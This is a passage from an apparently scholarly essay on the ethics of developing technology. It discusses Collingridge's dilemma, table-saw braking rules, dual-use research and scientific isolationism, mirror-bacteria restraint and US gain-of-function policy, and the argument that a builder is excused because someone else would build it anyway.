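Collingridge's dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, makes foresight harder still. When a technology is new, its developers can easily change it but don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, customers have bought it, manufacturers have equipped their factories to make it, and other products depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

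The dilemma partly excuses developers for effects that nobody could have predicted. It also gives them a reason to prefer designs that people can alter later, to watch what happens after release, and to act quickly on what they learn. It doesn't apply to effects that are obvious from the start, such as a spinning saw blade cutting fingers.

### Table saws with and without a brake

A table saw has a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated in *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) that about 49,176 people a year need medical treatment after touching the blade. This estimate combines 26,501 injuries treated in emergency departments in 2017 with a projection for other doctors' offices and hospitals. About 9 per cent of the injuries were amputations.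 The CPSC put the total cost at $3.97 billion, or about $80,650 per injury.

Since 2004, Americans have been able to buy saws that greatly reduce these injuries. The best-known system, made by SawStop, puts an electrical signal on the blade. When the system detects a finger touching the blade, it fires a brake that stops the blade. CPSC staff tested a SawStop saw by moving a probe, in place of a finger, into the spinning blade at one metre per second. The cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep. A cut of less than about 4 millimetres usually heals without complications.

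The CPSC calculated the cost of injuries over the life of three kinds of saw and assumed that the device would prevent 90 per cent of it. It discounted future costs by 3 per cent a year. The amounts are per saw:

| Type of saw | Expected life | Injury cost without the device | Injury cost with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench saw (small and portable) | 10 years | $3,503 | about $350 |
| Contractor saw | 17 years | $5,750 | about $575 |
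| Cabinet saw (large and stationary) | 24 years | $12,865 | about $1,286 |

The 90 per cent figure is assumed, not measured. The device can't help if the blade is not moving, if the hand moves too fast, or if the device is switched off, as users must do to cut aluminium or very wet wood. Some users may also become careless because they trust it.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the value placed on pain and suffering, which the CPSC based on jury awards and which made up 69 per cent of the total cost. If we leave it out, and assume the same share for bench saws, the saving per bench saw falls from about $3,150 to about $980. That is still well above the $129 price of the cheapest models.

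The cost of the device is less certain. An early staff briefing for the CPSC suggested it might add about $100 to the retail price, but that figure is old. Manufacturers would also have to redesign their saws, and the figures for this come from two parties with an interest in the answer. SawStop's co-founder said tooling had cost his company about $200,000 for its first large saw and $700,000 for its first bench saw, while the industry's trade group estimated $2 million to $10 million for each manufacturer. The CPSC estimated that requiring such devices would produce net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

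Saws already come with guards, but users' choice to remove them is a weak excuse for manufacturers to rely on guards alone. People remove guards for predictable reasons, such as to see the blade or make certain cuts. The trade group analysed 299 accidents and found that 35 per cent involved saws with the newer, modular guards. More than half of those users had taken the guard off.

The evidence on the guards conflicts. A study of injuries in 2017 found that the risk was about seven times higher on saws that did not meet the newer standard. Yet emergency departments treated an estimated total of about 30,000 injuries in both 2010 and 2021, although the newer guards had become much more common. Perhaps careful people were more likely to buy the newer saws. If the guards work, the braking device would prevent fewer additional injuries than the CPSC calculated.

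A manufacturer who leaves out the device may mean no harm. The saw is for cutting wood, and the person it injures is usually the one operating it. But the choice of design is a moral one, because the manufacturer knows that a fairly steady number of users will injure themselves and that another design would prevent many of those injuries.

Leaving out the device is not necessarily wrong. A higher price might lead some people to keep an old saw or cut wood in a more dangerous way. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the US agency that represents small firms, warned in its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that the rule would drive most, if not all, small table saw manufacturers out of the market. Patents also restricted competition. In 2017, after a complaint by SawStop, the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing and selling a rival saw with its own injury-reducing system.

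The CPSC withdrew its proposal on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings*, which covered several proposals, it objected to rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice or reduce competition without reasonably advancing safety. Manufacturers can therefore still legally decide whether to sell saws without the device. A rule would also have taken a long time to reach every workshop, because Americans had about 8.2 million table saws in 2017 and many will last for decades.

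### The victims of not developing

People can also suffer because a technology doesn't exist or because its owners keep it to themselves. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The forceps could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business. The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device in 1723, and within a decade forceps were standard practice.

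Volvo, by contrast, let other manufacturers use its patent on the three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Its engineer Nils Bohlin had invented the belt in 1959. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that it has saved between 250,000 and 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

The Chamberlens are a difficult case for Forge, who thinks people are not to blame for failing to prevent harm. They didn't injure the women whom other surgeons failed to save. Yet it seems clear that they did wrong by hiding something so valuable, and that the money they made does not excuse them.

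Gabriel and Kasirzadeh claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, by which they mean ones that could transform many aspects of life and do enormous good. They give five arguments, based on human rights, the duty to help others, the luck of where a person is born, humanity's shared contribution to knowledge, and injustice in the global economy.

Their argument from human rights starts with the claim that people have rights to basic goods such as food, health and education, and that others have duties to help those who lack them. Technology is often the best feasible way to provide these goods. Mobile phones, for example, have helped people in poor countries earn a living and get information without the political conditions that often come with foreign aid. So those with a duty to help may have to make the technology available, even if its owner would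 rather keep it exclusive.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that this argument may cover only some technologies, that the duties may belong to states rather than technologists, and that the argument loses its force once people's basic needs are met. These limits are partly why they use several arguments.

A right to benefit from a technology does not by itself give anyone a duty to invent it. The Chamberlens already had their forceps, and sharing them would have been far less of a burden than inventing them. A duty to develop also depends on some people being able to fulfil their duty to help only by creating something new. A government that is responsible for its people's health, and can fund a vaccine against a disease that is killing them, may well have such a duty. An individual engineer can usually help others in many ways, so she will rarely do wrong by declining one particular project.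 But she can't assume that declining is innocent, because deciding not to develop something also has foreseeable effects on other people.

A more general defence of development presumes that technical progress is good. Technologies such as sanitation and antibiotics have made people much healthier, and many earlier fears about new inventions were exaggerated. The presumption can allow exceptions, as most people's presumption against lying does. We could presume that a new technology is good until we have evidence that it isn't.

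This presumption is reasonable for a new kettle but much less useful for unusual or powerful technologies. The word "technology" covers both hair clips and nerve gas, and we can't learn much about either from their average. We usually know something more specific about what a developer is making. The presumption also concerns what will probably happen, and a developer has to consider how bad the less likely outcomes would be. A technology with a 90 per cent chance of great benefits and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe will probably turn out well, but it may still be wrong to release it.

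### Protective technologies first

If some technologies are dangerous and others protect people from danger, it may matter which arrive first. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He thought governments probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with great commercial potential, but that people could affect how quickly technologies arrived and perhaps in what order.

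In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute replies that Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. Locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition has probably stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them more expensive to develop, even without a direct ban.

Nielsen worries mainly that people often can't agree on which technologies are protective. He gives the example of missile shields, which trouble Forge for the same reason. Even a vaccine could help an aggressor who protected his own side before spreading a disease. Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects that surveillance will normally increase risk. In 2002 Bostrom also thought it would be good to get superintelligence early, because it could help people deal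 with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put superintelligence on a list of protective technologies.

These disagreements are a serious problem for anyone deciding what to fund, but some cases are fairly clear. Nielsen cites flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft, and a brake on a table saw is surely another. Where the effects depend on politics or on events decades away, he recommends that independent people with different points of view assess the work and regularly reassess it. That is good advice given Collingridge's dilemma, but reassessment helps only if somebody can still change the technology when the findings are bad.

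## May scientists ignore how their findings will be used?

Developers have to consider how people will use their work, but many scientists deny that researchers have a similar duty. Wolpert wanted scientists to publicise the possible applications of their findings and let others weigh them. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas (not Heather Douglas, who wrote about the dioxin slides) asked whether anything could justify leaving that judgment to others.

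### Scientific isolationism

A person faces what Douglas calls a dual-use problem when three conditions hold. First, she is deciding whether to pursue a project or policy that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge. Second, people could use that knowledge in both morally good and morally bad ways. Third, the risk of bad use is serious enough to make it unclear whether she may go ahead. Journal editors and governments face such decisions, as well as scientists. The third condition excludes most research. For example, a study of why bridges collapse could help a saboteur, but nobody seriously doubts that engineers may carry it out.

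A scientist can respond to possible misuse of her findings with a use assessment, working out how people are likely to use the knowledge and deciding partly on that basis whether she may proceed. Or she may find a way to prevent the misuse without losing the benefits. Douglas observes that scientists have often done neither. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the atomic bomb, said that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it, and argue about its use only after they have succeeded.

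The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin came closer to denying the duty outright. When *Time* magazine put a story about cruise missiles in its science section, he objected that the missiles were technology and engineering, and that the use and misuse of knowledge was "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists". Douglas calls the view behind such remarks scientific isolationism, the idea that people may make decisions about science without morally appraising the likely uses of the results.

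Marie Curie used a version of this argument to defend research with no apparent use, whereas Guillemin was disclaiming responsibility for harmful uses. She told an audience at Vassar College that nobody knew radium would be useful in hospitals when she discovered it, and that scientists should pursue their work "for the beauty of science". But she added that a discovery always has a chance of benefiting humanity, as radium did. Someone who relies on this general prediction about the uses of science can't consistently say that uses are irrelevant.

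Douglas separates isolationism from what he calls scientific libertarianism, the view that the state should leave scientists free to choose their own aims and methods. People often defend the two together, but libertarianism is only about how the state should treat scientists. It might imply that a government shouldn't censor a finding, but a scientist with the legal right to publish it still has to decide whether she ought to.

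Under the full form of isolationism, nobody has to assess the likely uses of scientific knowledge, whether researcher, university, funder or government. Under the restricted form, only individual researchers and research groups are exempt. The restricted form is more plausible and probably closer to what Oppenheimer, Guillemin and Curie meant.

### Two defences of the full form

Douglas begins with a presumption against full isolationism. Most people think that arms manufacturers should consider, before selling a weapon, how the customer might misuse it, and they think much the same about a company whose household cleaning products criminals can turn into illegal drugs. People can also use knowledge well or badly, so those who produce it should presumably consider its uses too, unless knowledge differs from other tools in some relevant way.

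Publishing a finding differs from selling a product in one way that Douglas does not stress. Unlike a company, which can turn away a suspicious customer or recall a product, a scientist can't choose her readers or take back what they have learnt. Caution therefore has a greater downside, because withholding a finding keeps it from everyone, including people who would use it well. Isolationism is also harder to accept, because the decision to publish may be the last point at which anyone can prevent misuse.

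One reply to the presumption is that knowledge is valuable in itself, whatever people do with it. Douglas is willing to grant this, but that doesn't make its uses irrelevant. If knowledge is valuable both in itself and for its effects, the natural conclusion is that both count. The effects would be irrelevant only if the value of knowledge overrode all other values. Governments should then spend far more on science and fund hospitals and schools only so far as they help science to progress, which few scientists believe. If knowledge is merely very valuable, somebody has to compare its value with the possible harm, and that requires a use assessment.

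The other defence, which Wolpert illustrated with the frog experiments, is that nobody can predict how findings will be used. Douglas distinguishes two sources of uncertainty: researchers don't know in advance what they will find, and they don't know what others will do with it. The first mostly disappears once they have the result, so it is a weak excuse for someone deciding whether to publish.

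Assessments of how a finding will be used can have some predictive value. Suppose scientists can describe a way to turn a result into a weapon and have evidence that some group wants such a weapon. Terrorists are then more likely to use this result than one for which no such method or group is known. The forecast may be rough, but so is a government's forecast of what rebels in a civil war will do with the weapons it lets manufacturers sell them. Few people would say that the government may therefore ignore how the rebels will use the weapons.

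A more careful defender says that assessments have some value but cost more than they are worth. Whether that is true depends on the project. Suppose one project in a thousand leads to misuse that does $10 million of harm, and an assessment would prevent half of these cases. Assessing a project is then worth up to 0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000,000, or $5,000, less whatever society loses when assessors stop harmless work by mistake. For projects with an obvious military use, the chance of such misuse might be one in twenty, and an assessment would be worth up to $250,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why assessing every project thoroughly could be wasteful, while assessing none could be reckless.

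Douglas suggests two ways of reducing the burden. A specialist agency could advise scientists, editors and policy makers on how people are likely to use different kinds of knowledge. Scientists could also rely on simple rules, such as assuming that research with obvious applications in war is more likely than other research to be used by militaries.

### Leaving the assessment to institutions

An agency of this kind might seem to support the restricted form of isolationism, since individual researchers perhaps need not assess the uses of their findings if institutions do. Some defenders of the restricted form argue instead that a scientist who abstains changes nothing because someone else will soon make the same discovery. Douglas thinks the appeal to institutions is more promising.

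It relies on a division of moral labour, in which different people or institutions each do part of a shared moral task. The political philosopher John Rawls gave the basic institutions of society the job of keeping the distribution of wealth just, so that individuals could pursue their own ends within the rules. Similarly, a lawyer argues for her client and leaves it to the court system to produce verdicts that are fair on the whole. A doctor does her best for the patient in front of her, while health authorities decide how to share out scarce treatments.

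Douglas gives three reasons why science might work well this way. Scientists and regulators would not both have to assess the same project. Scientists would judge scientific merit, which they understand, and bodies with expertise in security and ethics would judge likely uses. These bodies could also assess whole categories of research at once.

His first objection is that researchers can rely on institutions to assess possible misuse only if the institutions actually do so, and in 2014 they often did not. Ethics committees examined how researchers treated their human subjects, but were not generally instructed to consider whether anyone might misuse the results. Research without human subjects usually received no ethical review at all. Many funders asked about a project's benefits, but most did not ask about misuse. The United States had a biosecurity board that advised on publishing risky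 microbiology, but many other fields had nothing similar.

The second objection applies even if the institutions do their job perfectly. If scientists made at least a quick check whenever they saw a clear and severe risk that the regulators had not dealt with, they would have very little extra work, because such cases are rare, and they might prevent a disaster. It is hard to see how never considering uses could be better. The comparison with lawyers supports Douglas here, because a lawyer who leaves justice to the courts still may not help a client plan a murder.

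He rejects all but a weak form of isolationism. In this form, individual researchers and research groups need not assess the uses of their findings in most cases, but they must make at least a cursory assessment where there is a clear and severe risk of misuse. Even this weak form assumes that the institutions are doing their part. It also doesn't help a scientist with a dual-use problem, because such problems normally arise only where the risk is clear and severe.

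A further difficulty is that a scientist can't know that her project is an ordinary case without giving some thought to its uses. Douglas's simple rules can probably deal with this. A botanist who studies the flowering of a common weed can see at once that her work poses no serious danger. But she still has to consider the danger, so even the weak form does not allow scientists to ignore uses altogether.

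### The same defences in practice

Geneticists started the Human Genome Diversity Project in 1991 to study human ancestry and migration. In *The ‘ethic of knowledge’ and responsible science*, Natan Elgabsi identified four replies that the project's leaders and ethical advisers gave when people used genetics to support racism. They described racist uses as misuse, for which researchers had no further responsibility. They said a correct understanding of genetics refutes racism. They referred ethical difficulties to committees, and held that the value of the research outweighed the occasional harm.

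Replying that racists misunderstand the science works only when they have in fact misunderstood it. In 2015 a Finnish far-right group cited a respected historian's finding, drawn from the project's data, that Finns are genetically close to Belgians and northern Germans. Elgabsi points out that the group reported this no less accurately than the historian had. The group's use of the finding was abhorrent, and correcting factual errors does not address that use.

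The geneticists, however, were only partly isolationist. A report from their 1993 meeting in Alghero, Italy, said that everyone involved had a responsibility to strive "in every way possible" to avoid misuse of the data. Assessing how the data might be used would not necessarily have meant stopping the research, but it might have led them to present comparisons between populations differently.

For *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* (2022), Krouwel, Dierickx and colleagues asked a wider range of scientists how far their responsibility extends. Under safe-by-design, researchers consider safety from the earliest stages of their work and throughout the life of any resulting product. The team interviewed academics at ten Dutch universities online between March and June 2020 and analysed 29 of the interviews. Eight of these were with academics in biotechnology, eight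 in nanotechnology and thirteen in chemistry. Fourteen of the academics described their work as more fundamental and fifteen as more applied.

The interviewers first asked what the academics associated with safety, then explained safe-by-design and asked who was responsible for what. Everyone took laboratory accidents very seriously. Nearly everyone agreed that the later effects of research on users and the environment were important, but most did not seem to think about them regularly, and few regarded them as their own responsibility. "Our core business is doing the research," one said. Another said that he did not sell products, and that suppliers and sellers had to make sure products were safe.

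Their reasons closely match the arguments that Douglas rejected. They said they could not control what happened later or foresee what others would do, and lacked the expertise to judge it. Many also worried about scientific freedom. One argued that a researcher looking for new molecules should not have to hold back because of "potential safety issues way down the line". Some thought the pursuit of knowledge was an end in itself, and some feared early worries would lead scientists to abandon something useful. Several objected to holding scientists responsible for what others do with their insights, although nobody had proposed that. Krouwel and colleagues suspect they were confusing responsibility with legal liability.

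One academic disagreed strongly with the rest, arguing that society gives scientists the privilege of studying their subject in depth and that in return they owe society a warning about dangers they can see. A few others leaned the same way, and slightly more thought students should learn to take a broader view of safety.

Krouwel and colleagues concluded that these academics were, with few exceptions, not very open to safe-by-design. The sample was small, and the researchers measured the answers against an approach they plainly favour. The interviews also dealt more with hazards such as toxic products than with deliberate misuse. Douglas imagined that scientists would hand over the assessment of uses to governments and expert bodies. The study's most useful finding is that these academics expected regulators to play a part but also relied on the companies that turn research into products,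 and a company that hopes to profit from a product is not an independent judge of its risks.

### Fission and bird flu

Some scientists have tried to keep findings unpublished because of how they might be used. In early 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split, Leo Szilard feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. He asked physicists in the United States and France not to publish experiments on whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results that spring anyway, and American physicists then published theirs. Within weeks, German scientists had alerted their government to the possibility of a nuclear explosive. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a more successful system, in which American journals sent papers on uranium to a committee that could ask the authors to delay publication.

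Historians disagree about how much this secrecy achieved. By 1940, German physicists already knew the main facts and had started a uranium project. Some historians argue that the secrecy kept from them an American measurement that might have corrected a German mistake about graphite, a material that could be used in a reactor. Others reply that German officials knew purer graphite might work but thought it too expensive. The secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from foreign journals, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

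Szilard's assessment was nevertheless right, because people did use the findings to make a bomb, though not the people he feared. He lacked control over other physicists. His case also fits poorly with Wolpert's duty to publicise, because publicity was dangerous in 1939.

By 2012, research groups led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had produced variants of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and so perhaps between people. After a long argument over whether journals should publish the studies in full, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other researchers agreed in January 2012 to a 60-day pause on research that might produce H5N1 viruses able to spread more easily among mammals. The pause lasted about a year.

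No law required the pause, and Douglas notes that any of the scientists could have resumed work at any time. He takes the pause as evidence that individual scientists can delay research by months or years, which may be long enough for others to write new rules or prepare defences. But the pause applied only to new experiments, and journals published both groups' completed studies in full later in 2012. The pause was also easier to organise than Szilard's embargo. Forty scientists signed the 2013 letter announcing that the research would resume, and they were not competing with an enemy in a world war.

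### The warning about mirror bacteria

In both of these cases, scientists acted after the crucial discovery. In December 2024, a group of researchers tried to act much earlier. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Chemists can already make some reversed molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. None exists, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that the researchers thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

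According to the abstract of *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), curiosity and plausible applications had led some scientists to start working towards creating mirror life. The paper's 38 authors, from ten countries, warned that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences and natural predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. If so, an accidental or deliberate release could do immense and irreversible harm to people, animals and plants.

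Several of the authors were arguing against their own earlier plans. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that some had received a three-million-dollar grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". One author, the biochemist Kate Adamala, told Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list the steps to build a mirror cell and that none relied on a breakthrough that might never come. People who give up their own research goal have little obvious reason to exaggerate its dangers, which makes the warning more credible, but their estimates could still be wrong because nobody has observed a mirror bacterium.

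The warning seems to have had some effect. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the authors no longer believe anyone is actively trying to create mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have ruled out paying for it. This restraint is voluntary, as it was in 2012. Some of its supporters argue in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough", because if the technology became feasible, it would be hard to stop a determined person from using it.

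### Where the authors drew the line

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) quotes the central recommendation, that "research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted". The authors accepted that compelling evidence of safety could overturn it. They made no exception for organisms with built-in safeguards, but they wanted research on mirror molecules with medical or scientific value to continue.

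The authors therefore based their limits on what researchers are trying to make, and left most of the related knowledge open to study. This fits the distinction between inquiry and development quite well, because a mirror bacterium would be an artefact even if the person who made it only wanted to learn about life. It also lets researchers gather evidence that might show the authors were wrong, which a ban on all research into the subject would prevent.

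But a line based on goals is hard to apply when different goals require the same steps. A chemist who wants a longer-lasting drug and one who wants a mirror cell may need some of the same molecules and methods, so the first could unintentionally help create the mirror cell. By September 2025, the debate included such work. *Mirror Life* cites a *Nature* commentary from that month whose title was a question about whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop.

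A workshop in Washington discussed the same question at the end of that month. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which records individual speakers' views and no consensus, describes much of the discussion as being about a "slippery slope" from useful molecules to a living organism. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which had asked for the workshop, wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence. Andrew Ellington suggested that the line might belong at the creation of one important cell component, well before a complete organism. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk, and Nicholas Adams thought natural barriers might limit progress towards an organism anyway. Karl Thompson said significant evidence about the threat was missing.

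Stopping points have an advantage over a rule about goals, because outsiders can check what a laboratory has made more easily than what it intends to make. But an early stopping point could block useful drugs, and the organism it is meant to prevent may prove impossible to build or less dangerous than the authors fear.

Governments and international bodies became more involved in 2026. In March, according to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that researchers were getting closer to being able to make mirror life. ECOticias reports that the board called for a global forum to clarify the limits that research should not cross. In July, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, proposed a plan to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating it. The paper advised American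 policy makers to start at once on measures that take a long time, such as laws and treaties.

By then the American government had adopted its own policy. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, states that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance" because its benefits do not outweigh its risks. The policy withholds federal money from what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, broadly, work that makes a biological agent more harmful. In a summary for its researchers, Clemson University notes that the definition explicitly includes creating mirror organisms. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed this and reads the policy as also prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

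The policy goes further than the 2024 recommendation in one respect. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, it applies to research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the listed outcomes, so a scientist can break the rule without intending any of them. The policy also divides the moral labour much as Douglas recommended. Institutions must evaluate all their life-sciences research, including work nobody thought dangerous, and an independent body reviews the doubtful cases. But scientists keep some of the task, and Wain-Hobson thinks the policy puts responsibility squarely on a project's lead researcher.

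Critics doubt that researchers will be able to tell what the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research requires. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous research, says in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infectious-disease experts told Infection Control Today that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026).

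These complaints are about how to assess uses, and none implies that scientists may ignore uses. Vague rules are still a serious fault in a division of moral labour, because a researcher who can't tell which assessments she is responsible for may abandon harmless work or assume that someone else has checked her work. The policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026, and federal agencies have until about then to explain what it means.

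## Is a builder excused because someone else would have built it?

Voluntary restraint, like that of the researchers who gave up on mirror cells, lasts only as long as everyone takes part. An engineer under pressure to abandon a dangerous project may therefore say that her refusal would achieve nothing because someone else would take over. According to the replaceability argument, this means she does no wrong by building it.

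### Inevitable technologies and replaceable people

People often support this argument by claiming that the technology is inevitable. This claim belongs to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. Its best-known source is the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose 1954 book *La Technique* appeared in English as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" Ellul meant all the methods that people arrive at rationally and that are the most efficient in their field, whether in factories, medicine or government. He thought the pursuit of efficiency had come to dominate modern life, and that once people have worked out which method is most efficient, they hardly choose it, because the calculation determines which one they use.

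Determinism conflicts with the view that technology is neutral, but Oberdiek (1990), in *Technology*, noticed that both views excuse scientists and engineers, because nobody controls a technology that follows blind laws and only users control a neutral one. He objected that Ellul treats technology as if it were a person, and that a theory which seems to explain so much explains nothing. For example, a follower of Ellul can say that engineers adopted a method because it was efficient, or that they dropped it because they must have found something more efficient.

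A more modest determinist could appeal to competition. A country may build a weapon it wishes nobody had because it fears a rival will build one first. This explanation of why restraint is difficult doesn't rely on blind laws, but it also means that the rivals could avoid the weapon by agreeing to stop.

Whether a technology is inevitable and whether its builder is replaceable are separate questions. Suppose a government opens a chemical weapons laboratory, and fifty equally good chemists apply for one post. Each can truthfully say that the research will go ahead whether or not she takes the job. Yet the weapons are not inevitable, since the government could close the laboratory, or all the chemists could refuse to work there. Conversely, a technology may be bound to arrive eventually, but a gifted inventor who refused to work on it might delay it by twenty years, which would matter a great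 deal to anyone it would have harmed in that time.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who has a new doctorate, poor health and small children, and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such research. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably push the research faster.

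A utilitarian would have to tell George to take the job, since it would support his family and slow the research down. Williams doubted this was the right answer. He thought each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that a person loses his integrity if he must set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that useful.

Jonathan Glover took the utilitarian side in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as Glover, 2003). He discussed a scientist who admits that his country would do better not to develop chemical weapons, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover saw that this excuse could also cover a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody will always take the job. But he thought it was very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. According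 to *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College course summary of the paper, he accepted that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong.

The usual reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thought the answer depends on how we describe the act. It would be terrible if every biologist worked on chemical weapons. But if biologists took such jobs only when equally good candidates would otherwise take them, there would be no more weapons than before.

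Glover's main answer was that the choice usually does make a difference, because it affects more than who does the research. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. His refusal may make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking hypocritical. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover admitted that these side effects don't always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, much like George, might do more good by accepting.

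Glover also argued that a harm still counts when it is too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem as many people's acts being bad in total, although what any one of them does seems to make no difference.

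The bean example does not settle whether a replaceable builder is excused, however. A bandit who stays at home saves each villager one bean only if no other bandit takes his place.

### Sharing in a collective wrong

Someone can also do wrong by taking part in a wrong that would have happened without her. Douglas argued that a scientist has a reason not to join a group that wrongfully enables misuse of knowledge, even if her own contribution is insignificant. He compared this with climate change. One person's emissions may do no significant harm, but many people think she should still reduce them, because otherwise she is one of the people who together cause the harm. Similarly, if ten soldiers in a firing squad shoot an innocent prisoner, each is guilty of killing him, although he would still have died if any one of them had refused.

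Glover was suspicious of this kind of reasoning. Alexander Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to help bring them into it. Glover thought that someone who follows this principle may avoid doing wrong himself while other people suffer for it. In another of Williams's examples, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a foreign visitor shoots the other one. Glover argued that we might admire a visitor who can't bring himself to do it and still think he made the wrong decision.

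This shows that a person's reason not to take part in a wrong can be outweighed, but something has to outweigh it, as nineteen lives do in the example of the captives. If a builder's refusal would make no difference, nobody else is better off because she agreed, and the only benefits are her own salary and the satisfaction of the work. So the claim that she makes no difference is a poor justification, although a desperate need for the salary might be a good excuse. To justify her work by its results, she also has to claim, as George's colleague did in his case, that her replacement would do something worse.

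Being replaceable also does not free a person from making amends. A thief who takes a wallet seconds before another thief would have still has to give it back.

### A calculation

We can compare these claims with a simple calculation. Suppose a technology does an expected harm of h a year, after subtracting its benefits, and that a replacement would finish it d years later than the original builder. By refusing, the builder prevents a harm of h × d. But suppose also that the replacement is less careful, and that this raises the probability of some great loss L by s. Her refusal then adds an expected harm of s × L. Refusing is better overall if

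h × d > s × L.

Let h be 200 deaths a year and L be an accident that kills 100,000 people. The result depends on d and s:

| Replacement | Delay (d) | Added risk (s) | Deaths prevented (h × d) | Expected deaths added (s × L) | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, and almost as careful | 2 years | 0.1 percentage points | 400 | 100 | 300 fewer deaths |
| Quick and careless | 3 months | 1 percentage point | 50 | 1,000 | 950 more deaths |

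The two sides are equal when s = (h × d)/L. With a delay of three months, s is 50/100,000, or 0.05 percentage points. So a builder who wants the job only has to persuade herself that her replacement is slightly more than 0.05 percentage points likelier to cause a disaster. Nobody can measure such a small difference, especially in a person she may never have met. She also has an interest in believing that the delay would be short and her rival reckless, because then she can keep her job and still think well of herself.

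Glover considered the related worry that his view would have terrible effects if everyone believed it, because people aren't subtle thinkers and tend to favour themselves. He replied, in part, that a person can consistently hold a moral view that requires her to keep parts of it secret. It would surely be better to ask someone with no stake in the project to make the estimates, and to decide beforehand what evidence would change the answer.

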